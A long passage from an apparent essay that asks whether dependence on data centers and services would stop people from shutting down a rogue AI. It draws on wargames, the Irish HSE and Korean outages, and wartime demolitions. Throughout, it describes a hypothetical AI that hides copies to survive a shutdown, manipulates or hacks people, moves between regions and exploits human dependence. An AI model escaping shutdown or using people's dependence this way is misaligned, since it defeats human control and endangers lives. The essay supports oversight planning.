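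The players came closest to arguing about dependence when they discussed what ordinary people should do. In two runs, some suggested that civilians might help by destroying dangerous machines. Others objected that vigilantes could make the damage worse and wreck valuable systems needed to resolve the crisis. The players didn't reach a consensus. Someone who objected to civilians destroying machines might still have wanted the army to do it.

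Participants in every run also wanted backups for critical infrastructure such as finance, food and health care, because the AI had probably compromised the existing systems, perhaps too badly for people to recover them easily. Destroying systems that no longer work would kill few more people, so an AI can benefit from people's dependence on these systems only if it keeps the hospitals running while it takes over everything else.

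In every run, at least some participants thought that defending against AI cyberattacks would probably require more AI, and they wanted plans to keep AI development going during an attack. They would have had to spare some data centers, as would a government using Vermeer's hunter/killer AI, so they might have stopped short of a complete shutdown even if every hospital had paper records and a generator.

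### A pandemic that began with AI

Robot Insurgency is about stopping an attack, and the players never reach the recovery. RAND's Viral Uplift game comes closer to the plague in the Sable story, because AI helps cause a disease and could also help treat it. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten runs with 119 participants, including senior government officials, analysts and subject-matter experts. In the game, someone accidentally releases an AI-generated virus, causing a global pandemic. Several governments and other groups then race to get similar weapons.

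The players debated whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them. They also saw a conflict between security and progress in science and commerce. Their top priority was better biological surveillance and early warning.

According to ThinkTankWeekly's short digest *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (2026), the exercises suggested that containing advanced AI is probably infeasible, and the players settled on a mixture of measures. They saw a need both to restrict access to AI and to target malicious users, and they consistently prioritized expanding medical countermeasures, such as drugs and vaccines.

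So the players seem to have wanted some restrictions on AI and more medicine. Neither RAND's summary nor the digest mentions whether they would have let AI design the medicine, which is the choice that matters most for dependence on AI. A government could also expand its countermeasures without designing a new drug, by buying more of an existing one.

Similar exercises suggest that many players would have used AI. FP Analytics (2024), the research division of *Foreign Policy* magazine, ran a simulation about AI and biosecurity. Its first recommendation was to use AI to save lives, including by detecting diseases and designing, testing and manufacturing countermeasures.

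The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US nonprofit, held an exercise with the Munich Security Conference in February 2025. In the scenario, an extremist group uses AI to engineer a virus that infects more than 850 million people and kills 60 million (O'Prey and Teran, *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe*). NTI's report on the exercise (2025) still describes faster development of medical countermeasures as one of AI's great promises, but it also warns that a technology is very hard to control once it is widely used.

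In all of these exercises, AI is a tool that people use well or badly, and nobody has to wonder whether the model designing a vaccine is trying to kill the patients. This makes it much easier to restrict AI while still using it for treatment. A government could block public access to the models that are best at designing viruses and still let vaccine laboratories use them. Sable's survivors can't separate the dangerous AI from the helpful one, because the AI that treats them is the one that made them ill. People who would accept a vaccine from an AI in Viral Uplift might refuse one from Sable if they knew what it had done.

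### Players who unplugged every server

In an exercise in Washington, D.C., the players went much further than RAND's, according to one participant. When an AI openly went rogue, they shut AI down internationally by unplugging all the servers. The players included well-known AI thinkers and current and former senior officials. The exercise was based on *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast in which companies automate AI research and may lose control of the resulting AIs.

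The players still lost, because the shutdown took a few months and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. At the end of the game, most players agreed that it would probably outmaneuver them, perhaps by manipulating people, hacking, or doing something they would never think of.

Depending on the servers evidently didn't stop these players from unplugging them. But the account includes no patient deaths or halted food deliveries, so the shutdown may have done them very little harm in the game. It also gives no reason for the delay. Disconnecting servers in many countries could easily take months, but governments might also have stalled because they didn't want to lose their own.

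Finding nearly all the copies of an AI may not be enough. Suppose 20 hidden copies remain, investigators have a 95 percent chance of finding each one, and the searches are independent. Their chance of finding all 20 is 0.95 to the 20th power, or about 36 percent. With 100 copies, it is about 0.6 percent. If any surviving copy could do as much harm as the whole group, these figures are also *e*, the share of future deaths the shutdown prevents. A few months' delay could therefore make the shutdown almost useless, even if investigators then found 95 of every 100 copies.

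The players had also unplugged every AI that might have competed with the rogue one. Keeping some running might have helped, but the participant worried, much as Vermeer did about hunter/killers, that people might have to give such systems too much control.

The players judged the result in a discussion at the end and didn't act out the rogue AI's comeback, so the loss is better evidence of what a group of well-informed people feared than of what would happen. A hidden AI might have struggled to find chips and electricity after people had switched off the servers and started looking for it.

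### How much the games can show

Robot Insurgency begins with 26 deaths. A ten-hour blackout across the United States would kill more than 1,000 people if they died at the same rate as in Spain's 2025 blackout. Players who considered only the deaths so far would have had good reason not to cut the power, and their caution wouldn't show how they would act after a large part of humanity had died. Even the NTI scenario's 60 million deaths are less than 1 percent of the world's population, whereas Sable's plague kills a tenth.

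Their willingness to act is more informative, because people who would isolate data centers after 26 deaths should have far more reason to do so after 800 million. But the players faced no real consequences for that choice, such as losing access to dialysis or having to face grieving families. A two-hour game also can't reproduce the pressure that Gruetzemacher expects leaders to face when a blackout has been killing people for weeks and the AI seems inactive.

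RAND set its games only 12 to 18 months ahead, in a world much like the present. People there depend less on AI than Sable's patients do. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma, 2026) covers 26 other RAND games, and in nearly all of them players warned that AI could displace entire categories of workers very quickly. If companies had already let those workers go, a government would have fewer people to fall back on when it switched the AI off. Setting Robot Insurgency after those job losses would make it a better test of dependence on AI.

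The choice of players and options may also have affected the recommendations. RAND invited people who worked on AI policy or had shown an interest in it, and they may take a rogue AI more seriously than the average cabinet secretary would. The game also gave them courses of action to discuss. A group that is already considering a shutdown is more likely to recommend one than a group that has to come up with the idea itself.

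Four runs are also very few. Even if only half of all such groups contained people who wanted to shut down suspect machines, there would be a one in 16 chance of finding such people in all four runs, as RAND did. RAND also made small changes to the scenario between runs. And the finding is about what participants wanted, which may differ from what each group would have formally recommended to the president.

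Girven, who works on the games at RAND, describes their goal as "not prediction but preparedness." Some people doubt that the games help much even with preparedness. *Wargames inform present policy, not future incident response* (Valentine, 2026) discusses a 2024 essay about what happens once a company catches its AI trying to escape. Some of the people behind the essay helped investigate a real incident in 2026, but Valentine struggles to see how their earlier analysis could have helped in handling it. A game might be more useful in a crisis than an abstract essay, because it makes people practice particular decisions.

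Curi (2026) reported in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that AI companies have also started rehearsing for the aftermath of a disaster. Lawson (2026), in *The Day After 2*, complains that the news media treat such scenarios as evidence of the threats they depict. Lawson also criticizes the habit in cybersecurity debates of assuming that the public will panic. Players in two of the Robot Insurgency runs worried about panic too. Because the attacks and panics in these scenarios are invented, they aren't evidence of how likely a real attack is or how people would behave.

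To find out whether dependence on an AI makes people less willing to order a shutdown, researchers would need to vary that dependence between games. For example, hospitals could rely on the AI's data centers in some games and not in others. Suppose 50 percent of groups would order a shutdown when hospitals rely on the data centers, and 80 percent would when they don't. Researchers would need about 40 groups for each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. That is about 80 games and perhaps 1,000 players, whereas RAND had run 52 games across nine scenarios by the time Girven wrote.

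Smith and colleagues suggest that future players of Robot Insurgency might get a smaller version of this test, in which the government has already invested in protecting critical infrastructure. If those players were more willing to order a wide shutdown than the first four groups were, that would be some evidence for Gruetzemacher's view that leaders will act more boldly when they know people can survive the consequences.

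## Public services without their computers: Ireland in 2021 and South Korea in 2025

The players in RAND's games could shut down computers without meeting anyone who relied on them. In May 2021, during the Covid-19 pandemic, Ireland's health service switched off all its computer systems because criminals had broken into them. In September 2025 a fire shut down hundreds of the South Korean government's systems, though the power stayed on across the country, as it had in Ireland.

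### How Ireland's health service switched itself off

The Health Service Executive (HSE) provides Ireland's public health care. In 2021 it had about 130,000 staff, 54 acute hospitals and more than 70,000 computers and other devices. In March an employee opened a malicious spreadsheet attached to an email. The criminals who sent it explored the network for eight weeks. At about 1 a.m. on 14 May, they ran *ransomware*, software that scrambles files so that the owner can't read them without a key. They demanded almost $20 million for the key, and the HSE refused to pay.

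PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), a review that the HSE's board commissioned from the accounting firm, gives a timeline of that night. Hospitals began reporting the problem at 2:50. Less than two and a half hours later, at 5:10, network specialists held an emergency call and decided to cut all the health network's internal and external connections. The board learned of the attack only at around 6:00, when the chief executive told it. Before 10:00, the chief operating officer and the chief information officer had decided to switch off the servers as well.

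The shutdown also stopped systems that the ransomware hadn't reached. *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022), by Ireland's Comptroller and Auditor General, reports that local computers still worked at some hospitals, where the main problem was that the HSE had cut off access to national systems.

That morning, 31 of the 54 acute hospitals canceled at least some services, including outpatient clinics, scans and some operations. Radiotherapy stopped at five centers. Staff couldn't see the treatment plans of cancer patients partway through a course, and couldn't safely continue without new scans. The HSE arranged for private hospitals to treat urgent cases. Emergency care continued everywhere, the ambulance service wasn't affected, and the Covid vaccination system was offline for only a few hours.

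Everyone else went back to paper. Doctors wrote out requests for blood tests, and staff carried them to the laboratory and brought back the results. Hospitals could still take X-rays, but they couldn't send them to each other or compare them with old ones. One hospital had no list of its appointments, so it could deal only with patients who brought their appointment letters. A surgeon phoned a family doctor to ask the whereabouts of a patient who had already had the operation. With email and many phone lines down, staff used mobile phones and fax machines.

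PwC found too little data to measure how much this harmed patients. Many records were still on paper months later, and Covid and staff shortages were also disrupting care. So the Irish case doesn't give a value for *C*, the deaths a shutdown causes, but it shows that a health service can keep its emergency departments open without its main computer systems.

### Why the managers accepted the harm

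According to PwC's review, the shutdown was meant to contain the attack and assess its impact. The review doesn't mention any debate about whether patients could cope, so any account of the managers' reasons is partly guesswork. But the circumstances made the decision fairly easy.

The threat was obvious because servers were failing in many hospitals and the ransomware had left notes explaining how to contact the criminals. Subtler warnings had not led to a shutdown. Two days earlier, Beaumont Hospital in Dublin had noticed suspicious activity and alerted the HSE, which investigated and wrongly concluded that the activity came from the hospital rather than from the HSE's own servers. In March, HSE antivirus software had detected hacking tools, but it was set only to monitor. A rogue AI that stayed as inconspicuous as these criminals did for eight weeks might not provoke a shutdown either.

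HSE management later told PwC that the ransomware had encrypted 80 percent of the organization's systems. Much of what the managers switched off was therefore already unusable, and switching it off added nothing to *C*. If they had left the network running, they might well have lost the other 20 percent too.

They could also switch the servers back on later, and staff could use paper in the meantime. Some hospitals had manual procedures ready, and others improvised. PwC judged that the units best able to keep treating patients were arguably the ones that still relied on paper records. It took this as a sign of how much the health service needed to modernize, and recommended building more resilience into new systems. Without that resilience, modernizing would make it harder to keep treating patients during the next shutdown.

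The managers probably also underestimated the harm. According to PwC, the attack did far more damage, for far longer, than the HSE first expected, and the HSE's emergency plans didn't cover weeks without computers. The managers might have shut the computers down even if they had known this, since the alternative was to let the ransomware spread. But their willingness to shut down for what they may have thought would be days isn't strong evidence that they would have accepted months of disruption to stop a less obvious threat.

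### Four months to switch back on

It took 130 days to reverse a shutdown that had taken a morning. Engineers had to clean and check each machine before it could rejoin the network. Hospitals where the criminals had been active first restored their internal systems without the internet, then added a few online services, and finally returned to normal.

The HSE was more patient than Gruetzemacher expects leaders to be after containing an AI. Eleven days into the crisis, it still banned all internet access from its systems. But its emergency departments were open, so waiting was much easier than it would be in a blackout that was killing thousands of people a day.

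The criminals sped up the recovery by posting a working key online on 20 May, although nobody had paid them. The security company Mandiant tested the key, worked out how it operated and wrote its own program to do the same job. Survivors of Sable's plague would want to do roughly the same with its cures, though software is much easier to check than a new medicine. PwC couldn't tell whether the HSE would have recovered everything without the key. The HSE copied its backups to offline tape only from time to time, so without the key it would probably have lost a lot of data. Even with the key, it couldn't retrieve some information.

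The HSE spent €51 million responding to the attack in 2021. The auditor warned that this left out the costs of independently run public hospitals and the time staff spent on repairs and paper records. In November 2024 the HSE (2024) told a member of parliament that the total had reached about €102 million, including legal costs, or about €20 per resident. In June 2025 the HSE (2025) described the same amount as its investment in cybersecurity since the attack, so the figure probably includes both damage and improvements. Fixing the weaknesses that PwC found would cost an estimated €657 million over seven years.

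### One burned room in Daejeon

The South Korean fire began on the evening of 26 September 2025 at a data center in Daejeon run by the National Information Resources Service, which hosts systems for many government departments. Workers were moving lithium-ion batteries from a server room to the basement because managers knew that keeping them beside servers was a fire risk, and one of the batteries caught fire during the move.

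The National AI Strategy Committee's *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (2026), a government plan for preventing a repeat of the 2025 fire, includes a timeline of it. The fire burned for almost 22 hours and destroyed one server room on the fifth floor, but all 709 systems in the building stopped. Engineers had to get the air conditioning on other floors working before they could restart the machines there, and they spent over a week clearing dust from the room next to the destroyed one.

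The fire destroyed only 96 of those systems, so more than six others stopped for every one that burned. A missile aimed precisely at the room containing an AI's chips could similarly shut down the other systems in the building.

The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026) reports the findings of South Korea's Board of Audit and Inspection. Five months before the fire, an official turned away fire inspectors because the server rooms were a security zone. During the fire, the center asked firefighters not to spray water on the equipment, in case it harmed the network. This is a small example of people protecting something dangerous because they need what is next to it. The room burned out anyway, and the auditors criticized the center for failing to stop the fire from spreading.

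The government first counted 647 affected systems, then corrected the number to 709 almost two weeks later, after restoring the software that kept track of them, according to Asia Business Daily's *Number of Systems Affected by NIRS Fire Revised to 709*. Survivors who wanted to estimate *C* after a strike might find that they had destroyed the server holding the information they needed.

### What had a backup

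A government can back up a computer system by storing a copy of its data or by keeping a second set of machines ready to take over. TechRadar's *South Korean government learns it needs a backup the hard way* reports that 95 of the 96 systems destroyed in South Korea had data backups. The exception was G-Drive, where officials permanently lost 858 terabytes of work files. None of the 96 had standby servers, according to Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters*, so for most of the systems the data survived but there were no machines ready to use it.

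The lack of duplicate systems was only partly an oversight. In March 2024 one agency asked the data center to set up standby servers for a system in the most important category. The center refused to do so until it had settled its policy on such systems. Duplicates are also expensive. The government's plan for 2026 includes 212 billion won to give just 13 systems a second site that runs all the time.

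By 29 September, engineers had restored the main website for public services, postal banking, most functions of mobile identity cards, and a service for sending pictures and video to emergency responders. After that, they paid less attention to which systems had priority. Financial News' *BAI* (2026), another report on the audit, reports that the center had set no target recovery times and concentrated on the worst-damaged rooms. Twelve of the 58 highest-priority systems took more than three weeks to return. Important systems still came back somewhat sooner on average. After four weeks, 85 percent of top-category systems were working, compared with 62 percent in the lowest category, according to Asia Business Daily's *Restoration Rate of Government Network Systems Reaches 67.8%... 'Munseo24' Service Resumes*.

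The table compares the pace of recovery with Ireland's.

| Time since the systems stopped | Ireland, applications restored | South Korea, systems restored |
|---|---:|---:|
| About one month | 51% | 68% |
| Seven weeks (South Korea) or ten weeks (Ireland) | 86% | 98% |
| 95 days | 95% | 100% |

South Korea recovered faster than Ireland even though it had lost a room full of hardware. Most of its machines were intact, and nobody suspected that an intruder had access to them, whereas Ireland's HSE had to treat every computer as possibly compromised. People who bombed some of an AI's data centers would need both to replace the machines they had destroyed and to search the remaining ones for copies of the AI.

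In the meantime, South Korean officials found other ways to work. Immigration offices issued certificates in person and waived the fee. Asia Business Daily's *'NIRS Fire' Fully Restored After 95 Days... Government to Overhaul Infrastructure* reports that officials who had lost their email used private messaging apps. It also mentions trouble with postal deliveries, government purchasing and cremation bookings. The disease control agency, which lost its reporting system for a month, took urgent reports by phone. Within a day, it had local health centers entering most other cases in an online form run by Naver, a South Korean internet company. The form recorded about 95 percent as many cases as the official system eventually did.

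Some of these substitutes were just computers somewhere else. They worked because only one building was out of action.

### The price of one data center

The data center first estimated the damage at 59.7 billion won ($44 million), or 107 billion won when valued at the cost of replacing everything. Researchers working for the auditors estimated it at 351.1 billion won ($261 million), including costs to society, or about $5 per resident.

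These figures allow a rough estimate of the cost if the whole building were destroyed. If the other systems were as expensive to replace as the 96 that burned, replacing all 709 would cost 107 billion won × 709 / 96, or about 790 billion won. The difference between the two estimates of the actual damage, about 244 billion won, is a crude measure of the cost of disruption, and adding it brings the total to about 1 trillion won. If the disruption were three times as costly, because engineers had no building to return to, the total would be about 1.5 trillion won, or $1.1 billion, roughly $22 per resident.

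A government that believed a data center was running an AI that had killed a tenth of its people would surely accept this cost. Money is the wrong unit for *C*, and the strategy committee's account doesn't estimate how many people the outage killed, if any. But South Korea, a highly digital country, ran for weeks with many of its government systems down, and the problems people reported were mostly delays, lost files and trips to an office. On this evidence, people's need for the services in one data center would do little to protect an AI running there.

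Losing ten data centers could do much more than ten times the harm of losing one. After the first loss, people turn to Naver's form and their private messaging apps, but later losses could take those away too.

### Data centers hit in the Gulf

On 1 March 2026, after the United States and Israel had attacked Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates. Amazon confirmed this the next day and said that a nearby drone strike had also damaged a third center, in Bahrain, according to AFP's *Drones hit Amazon data centers, facility in Gulf amid US-Israel-Iran war* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* reports that Iran confirmed it had targeted Amazon. It also cites the Uptime Institute, which studies data center reliability, as calling this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of this size.

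The strikes disrupted banking, payments, ride-hailing, food delivery and business software. Amazon divides its computing in the Emirates into three zones, so that if one fails, customers can use the others. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that the usual backup plans failed because two zones were lost at once. The strikes damaged buildings, cut off power and set off sprinklers, which soaked the equipment.

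Many services came back quickly anyway. The business news site EnterpriseAM reported soon afterwards that the ride-hailing app Careem, the delivery app Talabat and several financial apps were running again. EnterpriseAM had also been knocked offline. It returned after moving to another Amazon cloud region and restoring missing data by hand from its own computers. Amazon advised its customers in the Middle East to move their computing to the United States, Europe or Asia.

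The damaged buildings took far longer to repair. At the end of April, Amazon still expected repairs in the Emirates to take several months, and its status page listed 37 services there as disrupted, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026).

The attack suggests that a local strike might hurt an AI less than its attackers hoped. If a food delivery company can move its computing to another continent within days, an AI with copies in several regions could probably do so faster. The attack isn't evidence about whether dependence discourages retaliation, because Iran was bombing computers that served other countries.

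### Ordinary software and AI

In all three cases, people mostly lost ordinary computing, such as patient records, email, payments and lists of appointments. Irish doctors in 2021 lost access to information, but they still had their skills and could examine patients and read new X-rays. If a hospital had let an AI take over reading scans and no longer employed enough radiologists, paper forms wouldn't make up for losing the AI.

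The Gulf strikes are recent enough that some of the affected companies may have been using AI to plan routes or answer customers. But they recovered by moving all their software elsewhere, so their recovery doesn't show whether they could have managed without the AI. A better test would be an outage that disabled a hospital's or a delivery company's AI for several weeks but left its other software running. Without such an outage to study, we can't tell from these cases whether hospitals or supply chains already need AI to function.

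Public services may be getting harder to separate from AI systems. The South Korean plan would close the Daejeon center by 2030, move all but classified data to commercial clouds, and rebuild public services around AI. This should protect those services from another fire, because a large cloud company can keep copies of the data at several sites, but it could also put them in the same buildings as commercial AI systems. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* notes that the US military uses Amazon's cloud to run a version of Anthropic's AI model Claude. Amazon was also hosting the systems that handled Gulf residents' food orders and bank payments, though not necessarily in the same data centers.

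### After a mass killing

Fewer people would be left to carry test results around a hospital. The number of patients per worker would stay the same if the attack killed both in equal proportions, but a plague would raise it by leaving many survivors in need of care. Some jobs also depend on a few specialists. The HSE had about 350 IT staff for its 70,000 devices, and within days it saw a risk that the people handling the crisis would burn out. The agency that runs the Daejeon center and several others had about 300 officials and 1,000 contractors, yet the government's experts found that it lacked people who understood the whole system. If half of these officials and contractors had been dead and recovery had taken twice as long, it would have lasted more than six months.

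Survivors of an AI attack would also have less outside help. Ireland had private hospitals, its army, foreign security experts and a decryption key from its attackers. Companies in the Gulf had data centers on other continents. If data centers were struck all over the world, survivors might have no working ones to move to.

Replacement hardware would be harder still to find. South Korea's cabinet approved 130 billion won for computer equipment less than four weeks after the fire, and there were suppliers to buy it from. Survivors whose chip factories had stopped would have to take parts from their remaining machines. This is a strong reason to prefer a reversible shutdown to a strike, which would leave little to salvage from a data center. After a shutdown, survivors could reuse the servers as long as they could wipe the AI from them.

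Some preparation would still be worthwhile. The experts who advised the South Korean government want a center in the city of Gongju to store backups, protected against electromagnetic pulses and chemical, biological and radiological attack. The stored data would be useful only if other computers survived. The government will also require agencies with standby systems to practice switching to them at least once a year. Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power, the state company that runs the country's nuclear plants, already does this by cutting the power to its headquarters without warning. One of its officials told the government's experts that such drills need a determined boss because they interrupt the company's services. Organizations that avoid these interruptions are unlikely to learn how they would manage without computers for a month.

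## Governments that ordered their own infrastructure destroyed: the Soviet Union in 1941 and Germany in 1945

During the Second World War, the Soviet and German governments ordered the destruction of dams, bridges and power stations that their own people needed, to keep invading armies from using them. The Irish managers who switched off the health service's computers, by contrast, meant to switch them back on. In 1941 the Soviet secret police blew up a dam, and the flood killed thousands of people. In Germany in 1945, many of the people who received a similar order found ways not to carry it out.

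### The Dnieper dam

Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941. Eleven days later, in *Radio Broadcast*, Stalin (1941) told people that wherever the army had to retreat, they were to take away every railway engine and wagon, drive off the cattle, and send the grain to the rear. They were to destroy any valuable property they couldn't move. Stalin called the war a matter of life and death for the Soviet peoples and said they would either stay free or become slaves.

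The Soviets could not move the hydroelectric dam across the Dnieper at Zaporizhzhia, in Ukraine, out of the German army's reach. As German tanks approached in mid-August 1941, Stalin signed a secret order to wreck the power station and blow up the dam, according to the museum article *The Dnipro Hydroelectric Power Plant was blown up by Soviet troops*. On the evening of 18 August, a team from the NKVD, Stalin's secret police, set off about 20 tons of explosives. Engelsberg Ideas' *The mighty Dnieper's war stories* reports that the blast opened a gap more than 100 meters long and that the river below briefly rose by up to five meters.

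The flood surprised villagers downstream and many Soviet troops. The Ukrainian news site Babel reports that the explosion killed Soviet soldiers crossing the dam and flooded units farther down the river. The flood may have been deliberate. The broadcaster RFE/RL cites Mikhail Pervukhin, who ran the country's power stations, as saying that it was intended as a weapon against the Germans nearing the river.

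The Soviet government published no death toll. RFE/RL says most historians estimate 20,000 to 100,000 deaths, while Engelsberg Ideas reports estimates from thousands to tens of thousands. The higher range is based on how many people lived in the flooded area. Many of them presumably escaped, so 100,000 is probably much too high, but a count of residents would miss the soldiers.

However many people died, they died from the flood and not from losing electricity, so their deaths provide little evidence about *C*, the deaths a strike causes by taking away services. A government planning to bomb an AI's power supply would have to count flood deaths separately if any of the power came from a dam.

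The explosion cut off part of the city from the Germans for a while. But Babel reports that the Germans had the power station working again by the following summer, and that they destroyed the dam themselves when they retreated. So the Soviet Union kept the station's electricity from a capable enemy for about a year. An AI with robots or human helpers could also make repairs.

The Soviet government could manage without the dam partly because trains had carried many factories and their workers east, beyond the reach of the German army. Kharkiv's tank factory, for example, moved to the Urals and kept building tanks. The evacuation lowered the rule's *C* for the part of the country that was still fighting, but not for the people who stayed behind. Stalin wanted the Germans to find "not a single pound of grain", so any village that obeyed completely would have had no grain to eat.

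### Hitler's order and Speer's objection

By March 1945 American troops had crossed the Rhine and the Red Army was deep inside Germany. On 19 March Hitler ordered the destruction of all transport, communications, industrial and supply installations in Germany that the enemy might use. The German Historical Institute's *Hitler's "Scorched Earth" Decree (Nero Decree)* contains the full text. The army was to destroy military targets, railways, bridges and communications, and the *Gauleiter*, the Nazi Party's regional leaders, were to destroy factories and utilities.

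Hitler also explained in the order why he rejected milder measures. Some people hoped to leave installations standing, or to paralyze them temporarily, and use them again after recapturing the territory. Hitler called this a mistake, because the enemy would leave only scorched earth when it retreated. That is an argument for a strike over a reversible shutdown, and the prediction was plausible, since Hitler's own army had just done the same at the Dnieper dam. But the argument assumed that Germany would win the territory back, which was no longer possible.

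Albert Speer, the minister for armaments, had argued against destroying Germany's infrastructure in a memorandum to Hitler. He read out parts of it at the Nuremberg trial in June 1946, according to Harvard Law School Library's *Transcript for IMT*. Speer had told Hitler that the economy would certainly collapse within four to eight weeks, so nobody had the right to destroy factories, coal mines, power plants or railways, which the population would need to survive and rebuild. He wrote that if the enemy wanted to destroy the basis of German life, the enemy should have to do it.

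Speer was most worried about bridges. Engineers who blow up their own bridge can put the charges in the best places, so the damage takes longer to repair than damage from an air raid. *The Wages of Destruction* (Tooze, 2006) describes how Allied bombers had already brought German industry to a standstill that winter by cutting the railways and canals out of the Ruhr, the main coal and steel region. Reliable links between the Ruhr's mines and the cities didn't return until 1948.

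According to a letter Speer wrote on 29 March, Hitler had answered that if the war was lost, the nation was lost too. Speer's letter says Hitler saw no need to preserve what people required for even a primitive existence, since the best Germans were already dead and the future belonged to "the stronger eastern nation". Hitler gave only military reasons in the order itself, so this account of his real motive comes from Speer. The German Historical Institute accepts it and describes the order as a punishment for the German people.

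### How people got around it

Speer's ministry lost its authority over the demolition of industry on 19 March and regained it on 30 March, after Speer promised Hitler unconditional loyalty. Speer then let local authorities paralyze factories and make bridges unusable without blowing them up. Critics at Large's *Opposition to Hitler* (2014), a review of a book on German disobedience by the political scientist Randall Hansen, gives the excuse for this, which was that Germany would need the factories again once it had pushed the Allies back. Hitler had rejected that argument in writing, but it allowed an official to disobey while sounding confident of victory.

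Speer also told the court that people dropped explosives down mine shafts in the Ruhr and hid the rest, and that the most important plants were given submachine guns for defence against demolition squads. He said that on 5 April he sent out six orders to preserve railway lines, in a general's name and without authority. He thought that in such a muddle they would at least cause confusion.

Others acted without much help from Berlin. In the Ruhr, two industrialists argued with army commanders about an important bridge that also carried power, water and gas lines. Tooze reports that the two sides agreed to make the bridge impassable but leave the lines intact. This was a small example of separability, since the army wanted to stop vehicles and the people nearby needed the lines. In Düsseldorf, the Gauleiter had explosives placed on the bridges, but someone either failed to set them off or was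 prevented from doing so. HistoryNet's *Disobeying Hitler*, another review of Hansen's book, describes officials who claimed to be following orders while they delayed demolitions until the Allies arrived.

Much of this resistance took place despite the threat of execution. Hitler had officers shot for failing to destroy a bridge and announced the executions in the armed forces' bulletin. *The Killing Machine Turns on Its Own* (Kluempers, 2005) describes a priest in Regensburg who tried to arrange the city's surrender. The SS hanged him and then left without a fight. On 28 April, rebel officers in Munich seized a radio station and told workers to protect their factories from the Nazis and so "secure work and bread for the future". Near Munich, SS men shot a teacher and a priest who had answered the rebels' call to raise the Bavarian flag.

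The German army still blew up a great many bridges. Speer admitted at Nuremberg that the orders for bridges had stayed in force and that the results were visible across Germany, Austria and Poland. Factories seem to have fared better, perhaps partly because destroying a bridge slows an advancing army, while destroying a factory has little effect on a battle that will be over in a week. Factory managers also expected to work in their factories the following year, whereas an officer could blow up a bridge and move on, and might be shot for leaving it standing.

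### How much of this was Speer's doing?

Speer had a personal stake in his testimony, because he was on trial for his life over crimes that included the use of slave labor, and a story about defying Hitler to save the German people could only help him. He testified that he had told Hitler outright that the war was lost. Tooze points out that no authentic record of their last business meeting exists, only Speer's "unreliable memoirs" and a mocking entry in the diary of the propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, who wrote that Speer had given in. By Tooze's account, Speer objected to the order but did not tell Hitler so in person.

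*Drastic measures to defend the Reich at the Oder and the Rhine* (Schwendemann, 2003) describes a second memorandum by Speer, dated 18 March, which it calls forgotten. (Speer gave the court the same date for his memorandum about saving industry, but Tooze dates that one to 15 March.) In the second memorandum, Speer proposed massing every available soldier along the two rivers and holding the land between them to the last man. He suggested that a few weeks of this might win the enemy's respect. About 1.4 million German soldiers died in the first five months of 1945. Speer thus wanted to prolong the fighting while sparing the power plants. A review in The National of Ian Kershaw's history of the period describes him as the decisive figure among the four men who kept the war going.

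The historian Ulrich Schlie still credits Speer with trying to limit the damage, according to a summary by CASSIS (2025), a research center in Bonn. Hansen finds good evidence that Speer did disobey, but rejects his claim to have saved Germany alone, because thousands of soldiers and civilians also took part, from Communists to at least one Nazi police officer. Hansen argues that such disobedience had a greater material effect than the attempt to kill Hitler in July 1944.

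Consistent with these accounts, Speer testified that after January 1945 it wasn't very hard or dangerous to carry out sensible measures against official policy, because reasonable people wanted to do so and were glad if somebody else took responsibility. This is easier to believe because it undercuts his presentation of himself as a hero. If it's true, his main contribution was to give cover to people who already wanted to disobey.

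### Why the two cases went differently

Several explanations support the same conclusion. In 1941 the Soviet Union could still win the war and had somewhere to retreat to. Germany in 1945 had neither advantage. The Nazi Party's evacuation plan that March was to march millions of people toward the middle of the country, with no arrangements to feed them.

Stalin also had more reason than Hitler to want the infrastructure rebuilt. He was far from the Dnieper and wouldn't drown or go hungry, but he intended to go on ruling the country and would one day want its dam back. The officials and managers who received Hitler's order would have to live in the Germany it was meant to create, but Hitler would not. He committed suicide six weeks after signing it.

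They also had some idea of what defeat would be like, at least in the west, because the Americans had taken Aachen in October 1944 and installed a German lawyer as mayor. In Berlin, officials were already planning for life after the collapse. Tooze describes them filling the city's granaries and drawing up programs for farm equipment and clothing. Speer testified that he gave food and seed priority over weapons on the railways. Officials would have had little reason to plan for next year's harvest if they had expected the victors to kill them.

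With only two countries and so many differences between them, nobody can say which difference mattered most, but a third incident helps a little. On 22 April 1945, German soldiers retreating across the Elbe at Strehla were so desperate to escape the Red Army that they blew up a pontoon bridge while hundreds of German civilians were still on it. Up to 400 people may have died. The war was just as lost there as in the Ruhr, and the soldiers belonged to the same army, but they expected a different enemy to capture them. This suggests that fear of the victor can overcome a great deal of restraint, although the comparison is imperfect because the soldiers were trying to save themselves and nobody needed a makeshift bridge for the recovery.

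The dam is weaker evidence than it looks because the NKVD prepared the explosion in secret, so the people of Zaporizhzhia had no chance to refuse. We can't tell whether they would have willingly given up their power station out of hope of victory, fear of the Germans or fear of Stalin. The Germans also sometimes spared things they didn't need. In August 1944, General von Choltitz chose not to demolish Paris because he decided it would kill tens of thousands of people for no military advantage. Some of the restraint in Germany may have had the same cause and little to do with Germans' dependence on the infrastructure.

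### Survivors are in a different position from both

The Germans were right to disobey under the rule from the first section. Destroying German industry in late March 1945 would have prevented almost no deaths, because the war was already lost and the western Allies weren't planning to exterminate the population. Both *e* and *H* were tiny, and *C* might have been a famine.

Survivors of an AI attack can't assume *H* is tiny. If they think the AI means to kill everyone, saving the power stations for the future makes sense only if they have some other way to stop the AI. A German manager could surrender a working factory to the Americans and hope to run it again by autumn. Survivors could hope for something similar only if they trusted the AI's promises, which they would have good reason to doubt.

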